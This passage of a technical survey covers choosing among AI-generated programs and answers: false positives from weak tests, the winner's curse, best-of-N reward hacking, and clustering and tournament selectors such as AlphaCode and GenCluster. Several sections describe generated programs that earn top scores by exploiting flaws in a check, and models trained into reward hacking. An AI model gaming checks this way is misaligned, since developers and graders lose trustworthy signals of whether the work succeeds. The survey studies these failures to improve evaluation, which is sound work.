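If a wrong submission loses as many points as a correct one gains, the first attempt adds 0.45 points on average, the second adds 0.07, and the third subtracts 0.06, so the system should stop after two. If a wrong submission loses twice as many points as a correct one gains, the system should stop after one.

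Rao, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times and checked its final answers against a reference. Three mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted answers from each of three groups, without knowing which group an answer came from.

| When the check first accepted an answer | Accepted answers that the mathematicians judged wrong |
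|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| At attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| At attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

Since the check had already compared the final answers with the reference, many of these were probably correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning would matter a great deal in a proof, but not when the grader checks only the final answer. AI judges found the same trend but caught far fewer errors. In the last group, one judge rejected 24% of the answers and another rejected 13%.

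Rao and colleagues also prove that the trend must appear if the check accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones, and if nothing is known beforehand about how often the generator solves the problem.

A system with a submission budget can use the number of attempts before the first acceptance as evidence of whether the accepted program is correct. A program that passes when 30% of the candidates do is usually more likely to be correct than the only one to pass out of a thousand, unless the tests are so lenient that many wrong programs pass.

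### Do stronger generators fool checks more often?

Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Iyengar analyzed the programs they released and reports the opposite, that stronger models have the higher rates. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of wrong programs accepted was 0.97, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP+.

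Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the check accepts, which is f. One can fall while the other rises. Suppose a weaker and a stronger generator each write 1,000 programs, with Iyengar's lowest and highest values of f:

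| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (f) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

A passing program from the stronger generator is more likely to be correct because that generator makes far fewer mistakes. But its mistakes are harder to catch, probably because more of them involve unusual inputs that the tests leave out.

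So upgrading the generator can make selection worse on the tasks that remain hard. If both generators solve a task 1% of the time and the table's values of f hold for it, the ceiling is about 40% for the weaker generator and 3% for the stronger one. Iyengar's figures are averages over many problems, and nobody has shown that they apply to the hardest ones, but a developer shouldn't assume that a check will work as well with a new generator as with the old one.

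When a check gives a score, part of the problem is where the developer sets the threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both sizes, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A developer can correct for this by moving the threshold, which isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests.

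### Planning how many candidates to draw

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses the formula to allocate a computing budget. It first runs a pilot on tasks with known answers, usually with 8 to 64 samples per task, to estimate how p, t and f vary between tasks. It then predicts the success of each plan that fits the budget, such as drawing many samples from a model that uses little compute or a few from one that uses more, and selects the best. It can also determine how strict a threshold to use and how many AI judges to include, which depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

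The variation between tasks matters because averages can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on one set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would give a coverage of 96%. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Iyengar tested the planner on tasks outside the pilot. In every setting, some version of it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of that plan in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model, for example, fell about 12 points short on the mathematics problems. The smallest budget didn't cover even one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model, so this rule produced no submissions. The planner instead drew three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36%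 of the problems.

On the same mathematics problems, the planner's largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but the plan it chose was only about half a point below the best. Most of the error affected all the plans equally, so it didn't change their ranking.

The planner requires pilot tasks that resemble the real ones. Its formula also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, but real generators often repeat themselves, and Iyengar warns that this could bias the results at large N. The planner also treats a wrong submission and no submission as equally bad, so it provides no reason to submit nothing, which was often the best choice in the experiment by Stroebl and colleagues.

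### Submitting the candidate with the top score

When a check gives a score, the system can reject every candidate below a threshold or submit the one with the highest score. Thresholds work badly when there are few candidates. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI judge scored patches for SWE-bench Verified. With only one patch per problem, submitting it regardless of its score solved 32.5% of the problems. Rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the system rejected some correct patches and had no others to submit.

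Iyengar gives a different formula for picking the top score. It divides the scores into bins from lowest to highest and uses R_b, the share of candidates that score in bin b or below. The highest-scoring of N candidates falls in bin b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. The chance of success is the sum, over all bins, of this probability times the share of candidates in the bin that are correct. As N grows, the highest-scoring candidate almost always comes from the highest bin that any candidate can reach, so the chance of success approaches the share of candidates in that bin that are correct, however accurate the scores are in the other bins.

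Suppose a few programs get very high scores by exploiting a flaw in the check:

| Score | Share of candidates | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% |
| Middle | 9.9% | 30% |
| Top | 0.1% | 5% |

Success rises from about 20% with ten candidates to 28% with a hundred, then falls to 14% with a thousand and 5% with ten thousand, because the flawed programs in the top bin become almost certain to appear. With an accept-or-reject check, more candidates never reduce the chance of success on a given task. But if 90% of the candidates in the top bin were correct, success would keep rising towards 90%, far above what a threshold between the low and middle bins could achieve.

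In tests with real scores, submitting the top-scored candidate sometimes did better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, submitting the top-scored patch beat every threshold Iyengar tried when there were at least two patches, and by 4.4 points when there were 16. Iyengar also tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak checks. On a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the top Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random answer that AI judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a random answer that one AI judge had accepted.

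## The winner's curse: why the top-scoring candidate is worse than it looks

A candidate can get the top score because it is good, because the check happened to overrate it, or both. Picking the highest score therefore favours candidates that were overrated as well as ones that are good. This winner's curse appears even when the check's errors average out to zero for each candidate.

Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. They wanted to explain why oil companies had earned so little from leases they won at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company estimates what a tract is worth and bids accordingly. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company that overestimates the most tends to win. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will probably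 be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will probably be above it. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported the engineers' argument with a mathematical model and showed that it holds much more generally.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of the same item. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the case where a selector uses one check to estimate the values of many options. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will on average get 0.85 less than expected.

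The shortfall is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because that option can win with less luck. The table shows three options whose true values are equally spaced, with the gap measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
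| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). An error in the original paper's simulation had made the problem look much milder, with a shortfall of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

### How much the winner's score overstates its quality

Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the check adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation σ, where σ² = s² + e². The fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality is

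h² = s² / σ²

A candidate that scores x points above average is then, on average, only h²x points better than average. Since the selector looks only at the scores, this also holds for the candidate it picks. The highest of N scores is on average σκ above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16). So the winner looks σκ better than average and is really h²σκ better, and its score overstates its quality by

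(1 − h²) × σ × κ

For example, let s = 2, e = 4 and N = 16. Then σ² is 20, σ is about 4.5 and h² is 0.2. The winner looks 7.9 points better than average but is only 1.6 points better.

| Candidates | Winner looks better than average by | Winner is better by | Best candidate is better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

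Drawing more candidates increases the overstatement but also improves the winner. At every N, this selector achieves a fraction h, about 45%, of the improvement a perfect selector would.

More accurate scores can help more than extra candidates. Suppose the system can run 64 scorings, and repeated scorings of the same candidate have independent errors. If it scores 64 candidates once each, the winner is 2.1 points better than average. If it scores 16 candidates four times each and averages the results, the error falls from 4 to 2 and the winner is 2.5 points better than average, with only a quarter as many candidates to generate. This works only if the errors change from one scoring to the next, so repeating a deterministic test doesn't help.

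Only the part of the scoring error that differs between candidates affects which one wins. A judge that gives every program three points too many still ranks them in the same order. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes such shared errors in its version of the formula.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the curse by moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the model above, this means multiplying each candidate's advantage by h². If every score is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the system submits the same candidate but with a more realistic estimate of its quality. If some scores are noisier than others, the choice can change. A program that scores 8 points above average on a check with an error of 4 is probably 1.6 points better than average. One that scores 5 points above average on a check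 with an error of 2 is probably 2.5 points better than average, so it is the better choice.

This correction requires an estimate of how much the candidates really differ. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) avoids that by calculating a range for the winner's true value. When the error is 4 points, a 95% range for a single candidate chosen in advance is the score plus or minus 7.8 points. To cover whichever of 16 candidates wins, the simplest correction widens this to plus or minus 11.8 points. The paper's method gives a narrower range than the simplest correction when only a few candidates are close to the top. It can also handle correlated errors and extends to the top k candidates.

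### With several submissions, the score only makes a shortlist

A system allowed k > 1 submissions can send its k top-scoring candidates to the hidden grader. Their order doesn't matter, so a scoring error matters only if it keeps a good candidate off the list. If the best of 16 candidates has the third-highest score, a system with one submission misses it, but a system with four includes it.

With 16 candidates, s = 2 and e = 4, the normal model gives these approximate values:

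| Submissions | Best submission is better than average by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 3.5 |

Submitting four candidates achieves most of what submitting all of them would. With 1,000 candidates, submitting ten instead of one raises the figure from 2.9 to just over 5.

The improvement comes from differences in true quality that the check can't detect. In this example, the true quality of candidates with the same score has a standard deviation of 1.8, and an accurate grader will accept any that are good enough. Candidates that share a bug differ much less, so a shortlist of near-copies loses most of the improvement.

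The overstatement itself is harmless because the grader never sees the scores, but it causes problems when the system uses the score to decide whether to submit at all, or when someone reports the score as a measure of success.

### Systems that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems that try to improve themselves. A language model answers questions by following a short written instruction. In each round, the model is given the instruction and four questions it got wrong, and it writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores these on a small set of selection questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang estimated true quality on 600 questions that were not used for selection. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and school arithmetic (GSM8K).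 Most runs used Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the current instruction, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection questions, the best-scoring version's real advantage over its round's average was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The normal model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. Its predictions were too high where the real effects were far from normally distributed, for example because a few versions were disastrous. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to 0.034.

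Keeping only versions that appear to beat the current one adds to the overstatement, because lucky versions pass more often than unlucky ones. With this effect included, the model predicted that changes accepted in the first round on 16 questions would look 9.0 points better than they were, and the observed figure was 9.1. The match is this close partly because errors cancelled out. The prediction was about six points too low for Banking77 and four points too high for the smaller model on TREC.

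Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and design of their main study before the first run. For every pairing of acceptance rule and number of selection questions, they did eight runs on each of four combinations of model and task. The table compares runs with 16 and 256 selection questions under the rule of accepting any apparent improvement.

| Model and task | Final score too high by, 16 questions | Final score too high by, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
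|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, scores on the smaller set rose by an average of 12.5 points even though the instructions had become slightly worse. More selection questions produced better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

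Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't improve the final results. One rule required the best version to pass a statistical test against the current instruction. With 16 questions, only three changes passed in 32 runs, compared with 69 under the simple rule, missing 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC. Another rule chose a version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Its runs ended 1.6 points below the simple rule on average (standard error 1.2). A third used a pilot study to estimate how good new versions usually are, and ended 2.1 points below (standard error 1.1). The last two differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests a benefit.

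The simple rule may already have been cautious because the system reused its selection questions. The current instruction won partly by luck on those questions, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. This fits the finding that, with 16 questions, the measured gains from later changes were 5.2 points too high, less than the 9.7 points the model predicted for fresh questions. But Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause, and requiring new versions to beat an inflated score may also block real improvements.

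They found the same overstatement in two existing tools for improving instructions, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B to answer the questions. GEPA rewrites an instruction after studying its failures, and MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposals. With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA's validation score rose 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 it rose 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. MIPROv2's score rose five points on Banking77, although its instructions were 1.6 points worse than the original. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't contradict them.

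A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't help it find better instructions. On a fixed budget, GEPA tried about ten times as many candidates with the smaller set. MIPROv2 tried about the same number with either set, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256, which took sixteen times as much evaluation.

Measuring the result without bias was easier than improving it. In their own loops with 16 selection questions, Hu and Tang could remove the average bias by testing the original and current instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used. This cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs. Detecting improvements of a few points would take several hundred questions.

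These experiments involved instructions, and results for programs may differ. An agent that succeeds on one run and fails on the next adds another source of noise, which would make the curse worse according to the formula.

Fresh questions help because they come with correct answers, but a second check with the same flaws as the first may not help. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study policies that researchers both choose and evaluate with predictive models. They prove that training a separate evaluation model on separate data doesn't always help, because both models can make the same systematic mistakes. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, they arranged the data so that no policy could beat random assignment, yet the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Real matching can still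 work, and one of the teams whose methods they criticized later found gains without relying on a predictive model. Asking another copy of the same AI judge to confirm a winning program is also a weak check, because the copy can repeat the first judge's mistakes.

### When selection makes the result worse

In the normal model, selection exaggerates the winner's quality but never reduces it. Selection can reduce quality when the system already has something that works and most changes make it worse. Suppose every rewrite of a program lowers its quality by 2 points, and the measured change has an independent error of 5 points. A system that tries four rewrites and keeps the best one if it seems better will accept a rewrite about 82% of the time. Each time, it loses 2 points and records a gain. Trying more rewrites per round makes this mistake more likely.

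Hu and Tang prove that this decline continues round after round if the selection questions are fresh each time and the rewrites stay equally harmful. Their exploratory runs on Banking77 seemed to show such a decline, but the main study did not, since its average loss of 0.6 points was within the margin of error.

Even without an existing program to protect, drawing more candidates can lower the winner's quality, as in the earlier example where a few flawed programs got the top scores. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this by replacing each score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true quality of candidates at rank u. The winner's rank has density Nu^(N−1), so its expected true quality is

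f(N) = ∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the formula gives more and more weight to ranks near 1. Their theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It assumes that true quality is bounded and that a larger N shifts probability towards higher ranks in a regular way, which best-of-N does when the candidates are independent draws. The outcome depends on how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the scale:

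| Among the lowest scores, true quality | Among the highest scores, true quality | As N grows, the winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | keeps rising |
| rises with the score | falls with the score | rises, then falls |
| falls with the score | rises with the score | falls, then rises |
| falls with the score | falls with the score | keeps falling |

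The rise and fall in the second row is usually called *reward hacking*, and Khalaf and colleagues call the opposite pattern "reward grokking".

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose programs are correct if their scores fall between the 30th and 80th percentiles or above the 99th, and wrong otherwise, as could happen if programs that exploit a flaw in the tests score higher than most honest solutions but lower than the very best ones. The curve then turns twice: the chance that the winner is correct rises from 51% with one candidate to 57% with two, drops to about 18% with 15, then climbs to 63% with a hundred and approaches 100% after that. The theorem does hold if r(u) turns at most once between the lowest and highest scores. Even then, the turning point can come before N = 1, in which case drawing a second candidate lowers quality.

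A developer therefore can't infer much about 10,000 candidates from a trial with 100. At N = 10,000, the result depends mainly on the top few hundredths of a percent of scores, and a small trial will contain few or no candidates in that range. This also limits methods that try to set N at the turning point, because they need true grades for some of those rare candidates.

In an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the best-of-N response rose and then fell. When the reversal was limited to the top 5%, a rule that sometimes chose lower-scoring responses did about 10% better than always taking the top score, starting at around 50 candidates.

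They also ran a more realistic test, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the true judge. This design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, an early study of how true quality changes as a system optimizes an imperfect reward model. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' runs, quality rose and then fell, and in others selection was harmful from the start. The larger model is also imperfect, so these results show how far two models diverge, and people might have judged some responses differently.

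### Rare but very large errors

How much a high score reflects real quality also depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that part of a high score always comes from real quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are much more common, and a very high score nearly always comes from one.

When true quality is normal and independent of the error, the average quality of candidates with score x equals s² times the rate at which the log density of the scores falls at x. For normal errors this rate is x/σ², which gives h²x as before. If the density of the errors instead shrinks in proportion to 1/x⁴ far from zero, the rate at high scores is about 4/x, so the expected quality is about 4s²/x, which falls as the score rises. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors from a Student's t distribution with three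 degrees of freedom, using s = 2 and an error standard deviation of 4 in both cases.

| Score above average | Expected quality above average, normal errors | Expected quality above average, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | about 0.8 |
| 40 | 8 | about 0.4 |
| 100 | 20 | about 0.2 |

Normal errors of this size would almost never produce a score of 40. With the heavy-tailed errors, about one candidate in 5,000 scores that high, and it is barely better than average. As candidates are added, the winner's quality therefore rises over the first few and later sinks back towards that of a random pick. A developer who measured only the standard deviation of the check's errors would miss this difference, because it is the same for both kinds of error.

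If the errors have a fixed limit, very high scores are trustworthy. When a check is never wrong by more than 5 points, a candidate that scores 20 points above average must be at least 15 points better than average.

If errors are independent of quality, selecting the top scorer can't do worse on average than picking at random, because for any given error, a better candidate has a higher score and is more likely to be selected. Selection can do worse than random only if the large positive errors occur mainly in bad candidates, as happens when a program raises its score by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task.

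*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which Khalaf and colleagues cite, shows that heavy-tailed errors in a reward can also lead to reward hacking when a model is trained to maximize that reward, even with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

A program's score is often the share of tests it passes. This can't exceed 100%, so no single error can push a program far above the rest. But when there are many candidates, a large number may reach the maximum. The score can't distinguish between them, and choosing one at random is limited by the precision ceiling. Doing better requires other information about the programs, such as which of them behave alike.

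## The view that grouping and ranking candidates can overcome weak checks

Two programs that pass the same sample tests may still give different outputs on other inputs. A system can find such differences by running both programs on inputs it generates, without knowing which output is right. The most hopeful view of selection is that, even if the visible tests are weak, the system can group the surviving candidates by their behavior on these inputs, rank the groups, and use its few submissions on the best ones.

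Grouping can help even without ranking. Suppose 10,000 programs pass the sample tests, of which 9,000 share one bug, 900 share another, and 100 are correct. Ten random picks include a correct program only about 10% of the time. A system that groups the programs by their outputs and submits one from each of the three groups is certain to solve the problem within three tries. On hard problems, though, programs can go wrong in hundreds of ways. The system then has far more groups than submissions and has to choose the groups most likely to be right. The systems below differ mainly in how they make that choice.

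### AlphaCode's one pick per group

AlphaCode wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++. To keep the programs varied, Li and colleagues attached randomly chosen topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem statement. The example tests removed about 99% of the programs. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed these tests, while on many others tens of thousands did.

To tell the survivors apart, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to write new test inputs from a problem statement. They ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs into a *cluster*. The system then submitted one program from each cluster, from largest to smallest, until it had made ten submissions. If it ran out of clusters, it went back to the largest and submitted another program from it. They found this order worked best, perhaps because correct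 programs tend to give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

The invented inputs can be useful even though nobody knows their correct outputs and some may break the rules in the problem statement, because grouping only requires comparing the programs' outputs with each other. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list of up to 100 numbers, and the model writes a list of 150. If the largest value appears twice, a program that mishandles repeats will probably still give a different output from one that handles them correctly.

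Invalid inputs can also split correct programs into separate clusters. If the list contains negative numbers when the problem allows only positive ones, two correct programs may disagree because one of them starts its search from zero. The resulting clusters are smaller, and a system that tries the largest clusters first may never reach them.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of clustering on 117 validation problems, with ten submissions per problem. The table gives the share solved by their largest model (41 billion parameters) and by a smaller one (1 billion).

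| Candidates per problem | 41B, filter only | 41B, filter and clustering | 1B, filter only | 1B, filter and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | 24.2% | 28.4% |

With either model, clustering 100,000 candidates did about as well as filtering ten times as many without clustering. The absolute gain was modest. For the larger model with a million candidates, it was 2.4 points, or about three problems out of 117. On a separate test set, clustering added 0.8 to 2.2 points.

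The example tests helped more. Without them, ten randomly chosen programs solved about the same small share of problems no matter how many programs the model wrote.

In ten simulated Codeforces contests, AlphaCode was limited to ten submissions per problem and averaged 2.4 for each problem it solved. When Li and colleagues removed the limit, it solved more problems but averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Correct programs often came early in the submission order, but some came much later.

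### AlphaCode 2 adds a scoring model

AlphaCode 2 used versions of Google's Gemini Pro model throughout. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it again generated up to a million programs per problem, now all in C++. The filter removed about 95% of them, leaving an average of about 50,000 per problem. As in AlphaCode, the system clustered the remaining programs by their behavior on invented inputs. It kept the ten largest clusters. A second model, trained to score programs for correctness from 0 to 1, then chose which program to submit from each cluster.

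This scoring model can help only where the invented inputs failed to separate correct programs from wrong ones, leaving both in the same cluster. It can't select a correct program outside the ten largest clusters.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for the original. Google DeepMind gives no separate figure for the scoring model, but most of the improvement probably came from the generator. AlphaCode 2 did as well with about 100 candidates per problem as AlphaCode had with a million, which left much less to select from.

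Its developers also tried letting people specify extra properties that a correct program should have, and filtering candidates by them. This raised the system's estimated standing among human contestants from the 85th percentile to above the 90th. That improvement came from a better visible check, since people knew things about the problem that the sample tests didn't cover.

### OpenAI's systems at the 2024 Olympiad

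*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes o1-ioi, a system OpenAI entered in the 2024 IOI. Because the IOI awards points by subtask, the researchers wrote a separate version of each problem for every subtask. They generated 10,000 candidates per subtask (the paper also says per problem) and clustered them by their outputs on 256 random inputs.

They took more care than AlphaCode's developers to keep the inputs valid. The model wrote programs that generate inputs and *validators*, programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. Requiring unanimity would be too strict because the model sometimes writes faulty validators, and just one could reject every valid input.

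The researchers scored each program using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing the public tests or producing errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each submission the system had already made from that cluster. Cluster size did not directly affect the ranking. The researchers tuned the weights by simulating submissions on problems from earlier years.

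The system rotated through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks. As an extra check, if a harder subtask included all the cases of a solved one, the system discarded any program whose outputs on those cases differed from the accepted solution's.

| IOI 2024 submissions by o1-ioi | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| 50 random candidates per problem | 156 |
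| 50 selected candidates per problem | 213 |
| 10,000 candidates per problem, no selection | 362.14 |

Selection added 57 points, a little over a quarter of the 206 that submitting everything would have added. The system finished in the 49th percentile, although its candidates included enough correct work for a gold medal.

In simulated Codeforces contests, the model had a rating of 1807 without any selection, 2092 when the researchers discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full method. As with AlphaCode, this simple filter contributed more than all the later steps combined.

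OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a rating of 2724. It had learned during training to check its own work more thoroughly. On problems where a solution is hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. The simple program gave o3 a good guess at the correct output, which AlphaCode didn't have for the inputs it invented. Much of the selection now took place before a candidate was finished.

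The researchers later ran o3 on the same 2024 IOI problems with a much simpler selector. They generated 1,024 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360, and they concluded that it no longer needed the hand-built clustering and ranking. The result shows that a better generator can make up for a cruder selector. But they gave no score for 50 random o3 candidates, so the selector may have contributed little or nothing.

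### GenCluster's tournament

Researchers at NVIDIA returned to elaborate selection with GenCluster, which they built for models whose weights anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the six problems of IOI 2025, which have 39 subtasks in total.

For each subtask, the model writes up to 5,000 candidate programs, and the system discards those that don't compile. The model also writes 100 input generators and 100 validators. The system applies the same 75% rule as o1-ioi until it has 100 inputs, then runs every candidate on all of them and clusters the candidates that give identical outputs. It drops a cluster if its programs crash or print nothing on any input.

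The system then runs a tournament between the clusters. Each cluster is represented by the program for which the model wrote the longest reasoning. In each match, gpt-oss-120b compares the programs from two clusters and judges which is better. Every cluster plays ten matches against randomly chosen opponents, and the system ranks the clusters by number of wins. Because AI judges can favour an answer for its position, each program appears first in about half of its matches.

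The IOI allows up to 50 submissions per problem. The system starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and submits one program from each cluster in ranked order. If it reaches the end of the list, it returns to the top and submits the next program from each cluster. Once a submission earns full marks on the subtask, the system moves to the next subtask.

With 50 candidates per subtask, GenCluster scored 332.27 out of 600. With 5,000, it scored 446.75, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. It was the first system using an open-weight model to reach a gold-level score at the IOI. The higher score comes from a single run, so the eight-point margin over the threshold could be luck, but the rise from 50 candidates is much larger.

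Submitting every candidate would have scored higher still, and the gap grew as the number of candidates increased.

Samadi and colleagues also tried other selectors on the same 5,000 candidates per subtask:

| How the system chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with those of all candidates | 314.22 |
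| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Taking the largest clusters first, which had worked best for AlphaCode, was no better here than picking at random. When most candidates are wrong, the largest cluster may simply contain the most common mistake. The tournament added nearly 150 points, so the judge must have recognized something about correct programs that cluster size didn't show.

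The table also shows that a poor selector can waste a large pool of candidates. Random picks from 5,000 candidates per subtask scored 300, less than GenCluster scored with 50 per subtask.

Choosing the longest reasoning did worse than chance, although OpenAI used a similar rule for o3. A rule that seems to work for one model may therefore fail for another. Length did help when the system used it to choose a representative within a cluster, adding 40 points. Samadi and colleagues warn that long reasoning can also be a sign of confusion. The results may differ because the longest attempts at a subtask are often ones where the model got lost, whereas among programs that behave alike, extra length more often reflects extra care.

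### What limits the tournament

This kind of ranking is hard even with a fairly accurate judge. Suppose the judge prefers a correct program to a wrong one 80% of the time and chooses at random between two wrong ones. In ten matches, a correct cluster wins eight on average. A wrong cluster wins eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so if there are 1,000 wrong clusters, about 55 of them will do that well. The correct cluster could easily rank too low to be submitted within the limit.

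If the judge's errors were random in this way, more matches would solve the problem. With 40 matches, a correct cluster would win 32 on average, and fewer than one wrong cluster in 10,000 would win as many. But Samadi and colleagues found that the score largely stopped improving after ten matches, probably because the judge mistakes some wrong programs for correct ones nearly every time. They themselves suggest that AI judges may have reached their limit here. Repeating a biased check doesn't remove the bias, as with the copied judge in the discussion of the winner's curse.

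The best cluster was among the top 50 on 35 of the 39 subtasks, but each problem's limit of 50 submissions covers all its subtasks. The contest allows 300 submissions for 39 subtasks, an average of fewer than eight each. The system can use more submissions on a hard subtask when it solves the others quickly, but it often can't try all of the top 50 clusters.

More test inputs don't necessarily help either. As Samadi and colleagues added inputs, the clusters became purer, meaning that fewer of them mixed correct and wrong programs. But there were also more clusters to rank, and each was smaller. Even 100 inputs can miss a rare case, leaving a wrong program in the same cluster as the correct ones.

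The selection tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing 5,000 candidates for every subtask. By the scores above, this was still a far better use of computing than doubling the number of candidates and picking at random.

### Have stronger models made elaborate selection unnecessary?

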